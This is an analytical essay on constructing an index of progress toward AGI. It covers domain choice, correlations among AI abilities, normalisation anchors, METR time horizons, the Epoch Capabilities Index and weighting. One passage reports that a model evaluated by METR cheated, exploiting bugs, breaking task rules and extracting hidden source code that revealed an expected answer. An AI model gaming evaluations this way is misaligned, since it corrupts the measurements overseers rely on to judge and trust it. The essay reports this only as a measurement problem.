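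If a domain doesn't correlate with the rest, the index-maker should remove it under a reflective model, because it evidently measures something else. Under a formative model, that domain may be the most informative one on the list, because nobody could have predicted its score from the others. The index-maker has to justify including it from the definition of AGI, because correlations can't show whether it belongs. Adding a domain usually makes a reflective index more precise, even if the new domain resembles the existing ones, but adding a near-duplicate to a formative index mostly gives extra weight to the capability it duplicates.

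GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0 on memory storage. If every system in a sample scores 0 on a domain, the scores can't correlate with anything, so a factor analysis has to leave the domain out. Choosing domains by their correlations would therefore exclude memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues call perhaps the most significant bottleneck.

The AGI Score mixes the two models. CHC theory is largely reflective, since psychologists infer each broad ability from correlations among tests. Hendrycks and colleagues treat individual tests the same way, so graders may replace a test with a better one of the same ability. But they treat the ten domains as components of AGI. Each domain contributes up to 10 points no matter how weakly it correlates with the others, and a system must get full marks in all ten to count as AGI.

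Some psychologists do define AGI reflectively. *Defining Intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) describes it as the shared variance in AI systems' performance across tasks, so AGI exists to the extent that systems that do well on one task also do well on others. This definition fits how psychologists use "general intelligence" for people, but it can't support a progress-to-threshold index because it sets no score at which AGI begins, and a population of weak models could have a strong general factor, just as people of low ability do.

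### How closely AI abilities go together

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tested whether AI systems show a general factor like the one in people. They took public results from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591 of 3,862 models. They used 12 tests, three for each of four CHC abilities: reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 among human tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores across models, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

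The four human abilities didn't appear beneath that general factor. Ilić and Gignac had planned a model with four abilities under a general one, but it produced impossible negative variances for two of the four. They then found an acceptable fit with a general factor and a single narrower one, which merged knowledge with reading. Some individual correlations also show that the human labels sorted the tests badly. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, was one of their reasoning tests, but it correlated at 0.95 with a reading test and at only 0.45 with another reasoning test, on elementary mathematics. Their choice of labels may be partly to blame, since HellaSwag looks a lot like a reading test.

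Other analyses also find that AI abilities are correlated, though they disagree about how strongly. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, therefore typically agree only a little more than two from different categories. *AI Cartography* (2026), which compares statistical models of leaderboard results, says many leaderboards make the "naive assumption" that each benchmark measures a completely separate ability.

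Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found more than one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* describes these factors as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes disagreements between studies about such factors mainly to changes in the models studied and to narrow sets of benchmarks.

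Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used principal component analysis to look for changes over time. The first component in this analysis is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. On four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding, it captured 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It captured 64% among models released from September 2024, when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived. If the drop is real, a model's score in one domain now predicts its scores in others less well, and an index with only a few domains misses more than it used to.

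Krakauer calls his results preliminary, and the drop is weak evidence. The 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from four. When he pools all the models, the first component stays above 90% throughout. Saturation may also contribute to the drop, because once most models score close to 100% on a test, the small remaining differences are partly noise and won't correlate strongly with anything.

He also reports that correlations between five benchmarks mostly turn negative, averaging −0.24, after he removes the first component. He takes this as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but most of the effect is arithmetic. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, so what remains after its removal must roughly cancel out, and that alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25 (our calculation). Two pairs stay positively correlated, competition mathematics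 with graduate-level science and school arithmetic with coding. This is more interesting because it suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate abilities.

Even a strong and stable general factor wouldn't prove that the domains are symptoms of a single ability. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor that summarises correlations from one that causes them. Scores could rise together because later models tend to be better at everything, because developers train their models on much of the same text, or because companies work to improve results on tests they know about. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share on the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, so the trend explains some of the general factor but not most of it.

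The biggest limitation of this research for choosing domains is that Ilić and Gignac's tests cover only four of the AGI Score's ten domains, and Krakauer's benchmarks cover much the same area. GPT-5 earns 36 of the 40 points in those four domains, or 90%, but only 21 of the 60 points in the other six, or 35% (our calculation). An index-maker who concluded from the correlations that a few domains could represent the rest might have put GPT-5 at 90% of the way to AGI. This is a strong reason to treat the domains as ingredients, at least until researchers have tested many models on memory, vision and hearing too.

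### Where the list can come from

CHC theory, a model of human intelligence, gives index-makers a century of data and many tests. It is less reliable for abilities that nearly all healthy adults share, because psychologists derived it from differences between people, and these abilities vary too little to stand out. These abilities can be the interesting ones to measure in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues fill some of the gaps by giving 2 points for common sense, such as knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, and 4 for not inventing facts, which a test of healthy adults has little reason to check.

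They leave other gaps open. Planning is worth 1 point, and the example task is to arrange a 14-day trip to three cities, which is much less demanding than running a project for two weeks. Social skill has no domain of its own and is spread over theory of mind (2 points), empathy (under common sense) and reading facial expressions (under image captioning). Nothing tests whether a system can negotiate or work in a team. They deliberately exclude specialised economic know-how.

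In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on cognitive science more broadly, using experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as tests. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which rely on those eight.

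This list is broader than the AGI Score's, although it mentions touch and smell only briefly. Generation includes motor control. Social cognition includes cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. Memory includes specialist knowledge, such as law, finance and medicine, and remembering to do something later, which matters for any long project. This breadth makes parts of the list hard to score. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

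They leave processing speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, though they want evaluators to measure it. Without its speed domain, the AGI Score would put GPT-5 at 60%. They also leave out creativity because its quality is so subjective, and cover related abilities such as mental flexibility instead. *AGC-Bench* (2026) gives some reason to reconsider excluding creativity. Across 83 models and six creative domains, one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance, and it remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). Creativity scores therefore reflect more than reasoning, though they may still reflect other general strengths. Whether creativity belongs in an AGI index still depends on whether "cognitive versatility" includes it.

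The AGI Score and DeepMind's list also divide up the same abilities differently. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics are three of the AGI Score's ten domains, and GPT-5 earns 29 of its 57 points in them. DeepMind puts knowledge under memory, reading under perception, and mathematics under reasoning and problem solving. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile and a comparison with people's results, but no total score. If someone averaged their ten faculties, GPT-5 would probably get less credit for knowledge, literacy and mathematics.

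*Samples of paid work.* An index-maker can also collect tasks that employers or clients pay for and use occupations or industries as domains. In 2025, OpenAI built its GDPval benchmark from tasks in professionals' own jobs, and the Remote Labor Index used freelance projects. This approach covers economic know-how directly and can include projects that take a person many hours. It suits a threshold defined by jobs, like the Forecasting Research Institute's. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) supports this approach by arguing that intelligence-style benchmarks fail to predict performance on real-world tasks.

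The main drawback of paid work is that it mixes abilities. If a system does a poor job on a freelance video, the grader can't easily tell whether it lacked memory, vision or taste. Digital samples also leave out physical jobs, and graders can learn little from a finished file about how well its maker deals with colleagues. Scores may also rise and fall together even though the occupations look varied. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which examines economic benchmarks for leading AI models, finds that a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variance in scores.

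| | AGI Score | DeepMind's taxonomy | Samples of paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical skill | None | Motor control | None in digital samples |
| Long projects | Planning and memory storage, but no project | Planning, goals, learning and memory | Yes, if the sample includes them |
| Social skill | Scattered over several domains | A faculty of its own | Little, unless other people take part |
| Economic know-how | Excluded on purpose | Part of memory | The main subject |

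For an index of human-level AI, DeepMind's list seems the best of the three for checking one's own, because it makes omissions such as teamwork and self-knowledge easy to spot. The AGI Score's list is easier to grade today. Samples of paid work measure something different, and adding them to a list of mental abilities counts those abilities twice.

### Whether a human taxonomy fits machines

Burnell and colleagues accept that some parts of human cognition may not matter for AI, and that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as taking in text without seeing it. An AI system can therefore have one ability but lack another that it depends on in people. For example, GPT-4 scored 6 out of 10 for reading and writing but 0 for vision, which would be unusual in a person who had never learned braille.

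If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, the list of domains has to cover what such an adult can do, whether or not machines differ from one another in the same ways people do. So Ilić and Gignac's failure to find four separate human abilities among 591 models doesn't show that any of the four is irrelevant to a human standard.

The poor fit matters more within domains, where the AGI Score relies on tests being interchangeable. A person who does well on one induction puzzle tends to do well on others, so a few puzzles are enough, but an index-maker has to check whether the same holds for machines. The correlation of 0.45 between two tests meant to measure reasoning suggests that a language model's result on one test can be a poor guide to the rest of the domain, especially if its developer trained it on similar questions. An index-maker who borrows human domains should therefore use more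 tests in each than a psychologist would need.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that two studies may seem to agree because they share a label such as "legal reasoning" while measuring different things. For example, DeepMind's taxonomy includes knowledge of historical facts under memory, while the AGI Score puts it under general knowledge, so a system could do well on one list's memory tests and badly on the other's.

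### Counting one ability twice

The AGI Score has separate domains for storing long-term memories and retrieving them. Versions of CHC theory differ on whether these are one broad ability or two. In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), Reynolds describes them as one. If the index followed that version, it would have nine equally weighted domains, and long-term memory would carry 11% of the weight. With the split, it carries 20%, twice as much as mathematics or any other ability.

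Merging or splitting domains can raise GPT-5's score without any change to the model. GPT-5 scores 0 for storage and 4 for retrieval, so it would score 2 out of 10 if the two were merged into one domain. Its total would then be 55 out of 90, or 61% instead of 57%. Splitting a domain in which it is strong would also raise its score. If mathematics became five domains (arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus), GPT-5 would have full marks in all five and a total of 97 out of 140, or 69%.

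There is still a good reason to split memory into storage and retrieval. Reynolds, who also splits it in his own proposal, wants to distinguish systems that can store information but not find it from systems that can't store it properly. A merged score of 2 out of 10 would hide how much weaker GPT-5 is at storage than at retrieval. The index-maker can keep both scores without doubling memory's weight by giving each score half the weight of a full domain. Reynolds reduces the weights part of the way, to 7% each, based partly on human factor loadings (how strongly each ability correlates with the general factor).

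Double counting can also happen between domains that look quite distinct. A model that handles only text loses the 20 points for vision and hearing, as well as the 8 working-memory points for sounds, images and combinations of them. What is arguably one limitation therefore removes 28 points, not counting the speed tests that need images or sound. Those 28 points were among the 73 that GPT-4 lacked, and 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from partly overcoming this limitation. In a person, seeing a picture and remembering it are clearly different abilities, so the domains may each deserve their place. But an index-maker should work out how many points each such limitation removes before publishing the list, because a single engineering change could otherwise look like progress in several domains.

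## Putting each domain on a scale from 0 to 1

After choosing the domains, an index-maker has to normalise the results, which may be percentages of correct answers, points in a game or the lengths of the tasks a model can finish. Two reasonable ways of converting the same result can place a model 7% or 67% of the way to the same threshold.

### Why "halfway" needs more than an ordering

An ordinal scale, such as a restaurant rating, only puts things in order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal steps in the numbers also mean equal steps in the quantity, but zero is set by convention. A ratio scale, such as weight, has equal steps and a true zero, so we can say that one parcel is twice as heavy as another.

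These scales differ in which changes to the numbers keep true statements true. According to the OECD handbook, an ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order. An interval scale allows only multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale allows only the multiplication, as in converting kilograms to pounds.

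If AGI Scores were only ordinal, squaring them all would be harmless, because it keeps the systems in the same order and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. GPT-5's 57% would become 32%, and GPT-4's 27% would become 7%. Taking square roots would be equally harmless, and GPT-5 would then score 75%. We couldn't tell from the order alone which of these figures is right, so we couldn't tell whether GPT-5 is more than halfway.

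When an index combines several domains, the choice of scale can change which system ranks higher. A system with 6 points in each of the ten domains has an AGI Score of 60, three more than GPT-5. If the index-maker squares each domain score before averaging, that system gets 36% and GPT-5 gets 42% (our calculation), because squaring favours uneven profiles and GPT-5's is very uneven.

The share of the distance closed doesn't need a ratio scale, because it divides one difference by another. Warming from 10 to 20 °C covers half the distance to 30 °C, and the share is still half in Fahrenheit (50, 68 and 86 °F). Dividing by the leader's value is riskier, because the result can depend on the unit. In an invented example in the OECD handbook, an index averages temperature and humidity, each as a fraction of the leading country's figure. One country's score rises slightly from 2003 to 2004 if temperatures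 are in Celsius, but falls slightly if they are in Fahrenheit.

The percentage of correct answers is a ratio scale for counting answers but a much weaker scale for measuring ability. Going from 40% to 50% on a mathematics test may take a smaller or larger improvement than going from 85% to 95%, depending on how many easy and hard questions the test has. The handbook calls interval scales "all too rare in social sciences". An index-maker who says that a system is halfway in some domain therefore needs an argument that the steps on the scale are roughly equal.

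### The lower anchor

The usual conversion is min–max scaling:

*normalised score = (result − lower anchor) / (upper anchor − lower anchor)*

This is the formula for the share closed, applied to a single test. Index-makers often add a cap, so that results below the lower anchor count as 0 and results above the upper anchor count as 1. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses the capped version for ten axes, including planning, memory and economic output. Its default lower anchor is a strong existing system, such as a well-tuned language model, and its upper anchor is a target such as the performance of a team of experts. A score of 0 on this scale therefore means that a system is no better than a good current one, whereas a 0 on the AGI Score means that it earned no credit.

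The OECD handbook's standard version takes its anchors from the data, much as the World Bank's "distance to frontier" scores do. One extreme result can then leave all the others close together on the scale. The Environmental Sustainability Index limits this by setting values outside the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to those percentiles. The handbook's other methods are worse for measuring progress. Ranks discard the distances between results, and z-scores, which count standard deviations from the sample average, don't include a threshold.

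The choice of lower anchor can change a score substantially. Khoja and Hiscott give results on part of SPACE, a spatial-reasoning benchmark from Apple. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, and people scored 88.9% on average. With zero as the lower anchor and the human average as the upper, GPT-5 scores 70.8/88.9, or 0.80. With GPT-4o's score as the lower anchor instead, it scores (70.8 − 43.8)/(88.9 − 43.8), or 0.60 (our calculation).

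A multiple-choice score is often better scaled from the score expected by chance than from zero, because anyone can get some questions right by luck. Suppose each question has four options, and a test-taker knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. The expected score is *p = k + (1 − k)/4*, which rearranges to *k = (p − 0.25)/0.75*. This correction for guessing is min–max scaling with the chance score as the lower anchor and a perfect score as the upper one. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer, and nothing for a blank, gives the same result.

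If the spatial questions had four options each, the correction would lower GPT-5 from 80% to 72% of the human level, and GPT-4o from 49% to 29%. The correction lowers weaker systems' scores more, so the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 grows from about 30 percentage points to about 42. The table shows our calculation of GPT-5's position for several pairs of anchors.

| Lower anchor | Average person (88.9%) as upper anchor | Perfect score (100%) as upper anchor |
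|---|---|---|
| No correct answers | 80% | 71% |
| Chance, if there are four options (25%) | 72% | 61% |
| GPT-4o (43.8%) | 60% | 48% |

The problem is worse when there are only two options. IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta, asks whether the events in videos are physically plausible. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models do only slightly better than chance. If guessing gets half the answers right, an index that counts from zero gives these models about half marks for an understanding of physics they have barely shown.

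The correction is only approximate, because test-takers rarely guess blindly. A model that always rules out two of four options and guesses between the other two will score about 50%, which the correction converts to about 33%, even though the model guessed on every question. That seems a reasonable reward for partial knowledge, but it means the corrected score measures an advantage over chance, not the share of questions answered without guessing.

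For an index of progress toward AGI, chance is usually the better lower anchor because it comes closest to "none of this ability" and doesn't depend on which model was available when the work began. An earlier model is a sensible anchor for measuring how much of the remaining gap developers have closed since its release. It's better not to mix the two in one index, because one extra correct answer raises the normalised score more when the lower anchor is higher. A domain that starts from GPT-4o will therefore appear to progress faster than one that starts from chance.

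### The upper anchor and the cap

The upper anchor should follow from the stated threshold. The AGI Score's threshold is a well-educated adult, so the test-takers' average of 88.9% on the spatial test is a plausible anchor if they were reasonably well educated. A perfect score is a poor anchor because even experts can't get full marks on a test with faulty or ambiguous questions, so a system might outperform everyone and still never reach the top of the scale.

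Atari video games are the classic case of scaling by human performance. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained DeepMind's DQN program on 49 games, each with its own scoring system. For each game, they set the score from random play at 0% and a professional games tester's score at 100%, and they didn't cap the results. DQN reached about 2,500% in Video Pinball but 0% in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long sequence of moves before earning any points. The average of those two results is about 1,250%, although the program had learned nothing useful in one of the games. With a cap at 100%, the average would be 50%.

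The same issue arose as programs improved. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) presented *Agent57*, the first program to beat the human standard in every game of a common set of 57. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, had a higher uncapped average, although it fell below the human standard in several games. Agent57 had the higher capped average, which counts only progress up to the human standard.

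The human standard was fairly low, since the tester had practised each game for only about two hours. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, proposed using human world records as the upper anchor and argued that earlier claims of superhuman play may have been inaccurate. When a system is said to have reached "human level", readers need to know whether that means the level of a competent newcomer or of the best player in the world.

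If the threshold is human-level ability in every domain, a cap is appropriate, because extra mathematical skill doesn't bring a system closer to remembering yesterday's conversation. The cap still discards information. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics, so a successor that solves research problems can't score higher there. Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, but it gets the same 3 points in the speed domain as it would for being just fast enough.

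Some of the performance that the cap discards may affect other domains. Khoja and Hiscott say that models match or far exceed people in working memory for text, and use it to imitate long-term memory by holding a great deal of text at once. They call this a "capability contortion" and consider it impractical over weeks or months, but it may be good enough for a job that takes an afternoon. Publishing the uncapped results next to the index would let readers see such strengths without inflating the total.

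### Linear or logarithmic distance

So far, the scaling gives equal credit for equal steps in the raw result. This becomes doubtful when results vary by a factor of a hundred or more, as they do on the time horizon measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

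To estimate a model's time horizon, METR times skilled professionals on software tasks and has the model attempt each task several times. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the task's length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length here means how long the task takes a person, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

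In a January update to its estimates, METR (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes. In a March post about the assumptions behind its model, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the top performer, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. We rounded this to 12 hours and calculated what share of the gap Opus 4.6 would have closed if an index used GPT-4's horizon as its lower anchor and a working week, month or year as its upper anchor.

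| Upper anchor | Linear share | Logarithmic share | Doublings still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 30% | 82% | 1.7 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 7% | 67% | 3.8 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 0.6% | 51% | 7.4 |

GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes, Opus 4.6's is 12 hours, and a working month is 167 hours. On a linear scale, Opus 4.6 has covered (12 h − 3.5 min)/(167 h − 3.5 min), or about 7%, of the distance from GPT-4 to a working month. On a logarithmic scale, the share is log(12 h/3.5 min)/log(167 h/3.5 min), or 67%, because the horizon has doubled about 7.7 times since GPT-4 and reaching a working month takes about 11.5 doublings.

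The two scales are sensitive to different anchors. Raising the threshold from a week to a year cuts the linear share to a fiftieth of its value but leaves the logarithmic share above half. The lower anchor hardly affects the linear share, because a few minutes are negligible next to 167 hours, but it matters on the logarithmic scale. In a January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) says it doesn't matter for the growth trend whether the horizon of GPT-2, a model from 2019, was half a second or three seconds. On a logarithmic scale that starts at GPT-4, Opus 4.6 is 67% of the way to a working month. Starting at GPT-2 instead raises that to 78% with the three-second figure, or 81% with the half-second one (our calculation). A logarithmic scale also can't include a system that fails every task, since zero has no logarithm. Zeros cause the same difficulty in a geometric mean.

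#### What could justify either scale

METR's statistical model gives one reason to use logarithms. On its curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are *(h/t)^β*, where *h* is the model's horizon, *t* is the length of the task and *β* is the steepness of the curve. Doubling the horizon multiplies the odds by 2^*β*, whether the task takes a minute or a week. METR estimates a separate *β* for each model, so this factor isn't exactly constant across models. However, METR reports in its March post that a single *β* for all models gave better predictions for tasks left out of the estimate. The logarithm of the horizon is therefore a natural scale for the test results, though this doesn't show that multiplying the odds by a given factor always brings a system equally closer to AGI.

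Growth trends also support using a logarithmic scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential trend fits horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line does. If horizons double at a steady rate, equal steps on the logarithmic scale take equal amounts of time, which makes forecasting easier. But the rate hasn't been entirely steady, since METR's January update gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and only 89 days since 2024.

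The linear scale would make sense if the index were meant to measure how many hours of human work a system can take over. METR's post on limitations gives good reasons not to read the horizon this way. Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if the system needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

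The income scale in the Human Development Index has a fuller justification. The United Nations Development Programme takes the logarithm of income per person before scaling it between $100 and $75,000, because an extra $1,000 does much more for someone who earns $1,000 than for someone who earns $50,000. Most people would agree with this claim about the value of income. On this scale, a country with an income of $10,000 per person scores 70%, compared with 13% on a linear scale (our calculation).

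A similar claim about time horizons is much harder to defend, because it implies that an employer gains as much when a model goes from 3.5-minute tasks to 7-minute tasks as when it goes from 12-hour tasks to 24-hour tasks. The arguments from odds and from growth are better, but they support narrower conclusions. An index-maker can use the logarithmic share to describe a trend, and should publish the number of doublings with it, but a score of 67% isn't evidence that two-thirds of the work is done or that two-thirds of the benefit has been gained.

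The upper anchor may not exist. METR's post on limitations says there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, in which case any finite horizon is 0% of the way on both scales. A curve that levels off would avoid this problem. Chojecki uses one for part of his memory axis, based on a system's half-life, the time it takes to forget half of what it has learned. Before the final scaling, a system that never forgets scores 1 on this component, a system with the shortest acceptable half-life scores 0.37, and a system with twice that half-life scores 0.61. But someone has to choose the shortest acceptable half-life, and that choice affects the score much as a finite threshold would.

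#### How much weight the horizon can bear

METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was between 6 and 24 hours, the model was between 15% and 60% of the way to a working week on a linear scale, and between 71% and 92% on a logarithmic scale (our calculation). The estimate also depends on a small number of tasks. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7.

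All three thresholds in the table were beyond the range of METR's tasks at the time. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. A month of work may also differ in kind from a day of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others.

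The times also depend on who does the work. METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task with little background on it, like new hires. METR says its figures probably overestimate how long the tasks would take an expert who does equivalent work every day.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon can represent at most part of a general index. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, and it estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that the horizon greatly overstates the length of task that models can handle, even in research work.

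Cheating has made recent models harder to place on the scale. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs or broke task rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR says the measured horizon depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating attempts.

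*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The longer tasks should make it easier to test whether models have reached thresholds such as a working week, but the results on open-ended work suggest that a single time horizon hides large differences between kinds of work.

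### A scale with no end point

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks without a chosen upper anchor. It uses an item-response model, a method psychometricians developed to compare people who have answered different sets of questions.

Epoch AI starts with a table of models and benchmarks that has many gaps, because nobody has run every model on every test. It assumes that each model *m* has a single ability *C*, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which says how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

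*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. GPT-5, with an ability of 150, should score 50% on it, a model with an ability of 162 should score 77%, and one with an ability of 130 should score 12% (our calculation).

A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predictions closest to the actual scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their tests. Epoch sets the units by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

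The curve has the same shape as METR's, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from how models perform. Epoch's scale therefore has no human reference point, but it also has no ceiling, because Epoch can add a harder benchmark when models approach full marks on an existing one. Earlier scores remain roughly comparable because some models have been tested on both.

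The result is an interval scale with an arbitrary zero. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. GPT-5's score of 150 therefore doesn't mean it has 15% more ability than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130. The claim that the intervals are equal depends on the assumed curve. With a differently shaped curve, Epoch could fit the same scores with abilities closer together in one part of the scale and further apart in another.

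The index can't show what share of the gap has been closed, because nothing in the data favours one end point over another. An end point of 175 would put GPT-5 at 44% of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an end point of 200 would put it at 29% (our calculation). An index-maker could set the end point by giving people the same benchmarks and estimating their ability in the same way, but the estimate would depend heavily on which benchmarks were included, because a well-educated adult would do better than GPT-5 at remembering last week's events and worse at answering questions about chemistry. A single ability score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses across domains. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage won't show up if no benchmark tests it, and adding one such benchmark to a large collection would change the model's overall score only a little.

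The index works better for comparing rates of progress. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that progress on a benchmark index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger thezvi identifies the index as Epoch's ECI in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI).

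A ratio of two rates doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit, so this comparison needs no end point, but it does need equal intervals. If the assumed curve stretches the upper part of the scale, steady progress will look like acceleration. METR gives other reasons for caution, including that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

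An index-maker can also use an item-response model within each domain and keep human anchors for the end points. The model assumes a single ability, which is more plausible for ten tests of spatial reasoning than for a mixture of coding, chemistry and memory. It would put the ten tests on one scale, and the index-maker could then set 0 at the ability of a system that scores slightly above chance, and 1 at the ability estimated for well-educated adults who took the same tests. Pure guessing can't be the lower anchor here because the model's curve starts at zero correct answers. Scores therefore need a correction for chance before fitting, which makes a pure guesser's ability infinitely low.

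## Setting the weights

Once every domain has a score from 0 to 1, the index-maker multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to 100%, and the ratio of two weights determines how much gain in one domain makes up for a loss in the other. People usually read weights more broadly, as statements of importance. In the AGI Score, for example, each of the ten domains has a weight of 10%, so speed seems to matter as much as memory storage.

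### Weights as exchange rates

*Tools for Composite Indicators Building* (Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, 2005), a European Commission guide that preceded the OECD handbook, stresses that weights in a sum are rates of substitution and don't indicate importance. On the AGI Score, a model that loses half its calculus ability but learns to draw circles quickly with a mouse loses one point and gains another. Its total stays the same, even if nobody thinks the two abilities are equally important.

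The exchange rate also depends on the anchors, the raw results that count as 0 and 1. Each extra unit of raw result adds this much to the index:

*weight / (upper anchor − lower anchor)*

The credit an index gives for an improvement on a test depends on where the test's scale starts, as well as on the test's weight. Suppose an index gives a 10% weight to the SPACE benchmark of spatial reasoning, on which people average 88.9%. If the scale runs from zero to the human average, each extra percentage point on the test adds 10/88.9, or 0.11 points, to the index. If the scale starts from GPT-4o's 43.8% instead, each extra percentage point adds 10/45.1, or 0.22 points, about twice as much (our calculation).

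The upper anchor matters in the same way. If METR's time horizon also has a weight of 10% and is scored on a linear scale, an extra hour adds 0.25 points when the threshold is a working week and only 0.06 when it is a working month. On a logarithmic scale, each extra hour adds less as the horizon grows. With a working week as the threshold and GPT-4's 3.5 minutes as the baseline, going from one hour to two adds about 1.1 points, and going from 38 hours to 39 adds 0.04.

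An index-maker can check a set of weights by writing out the trade-offs it implies. With zero as the lower anchor for spatial reasoning and a working week as the upper anchor for the linear time horizon, an extra hour of horizon adds as much to the index as about 2.2 percentage points on the spatial test. If that trade-off seems wrong, the weight or one of the anchors needs to change.

### How far the weights can move GPT-5's score

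Weights matter only when a profile is uneven. If GPT-5 had 5.7 points in every domain, its score would be 57% with any weights. A system with full marks in every domain would always score 100%, so changing the weights can change the score of a system below the threshold but doesn't move the threshold itself.

GPT-5's actual scores are very uneven across domains, so the choice of weights can change its overall score a lot. If every weight must lie between 5% and 15%, the overall score is highest when GPT-5's five best domains (mathematics, reading and writing, knowledge, reasoning and hearing) get 15% each and the rest get 5% each. The five best domains have 42 points in total and the others have 15, so the highest possible score is 1.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 15, or 70.5%. Swapping the weights gives the lowest possible score, 43.5% (our calculation).

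Each percentage point by which the weights may depart from 10% extends the range of possible scores by 2.7 points in both directions. If critics agreed that no domain deserved less than 8% or more than 12%, GPT-5 would score between 51.6% and 62.4%, and the claim that it was more than halfway would still hold. With limits of 5% and 15%, whether that claim holds depends on the weights.

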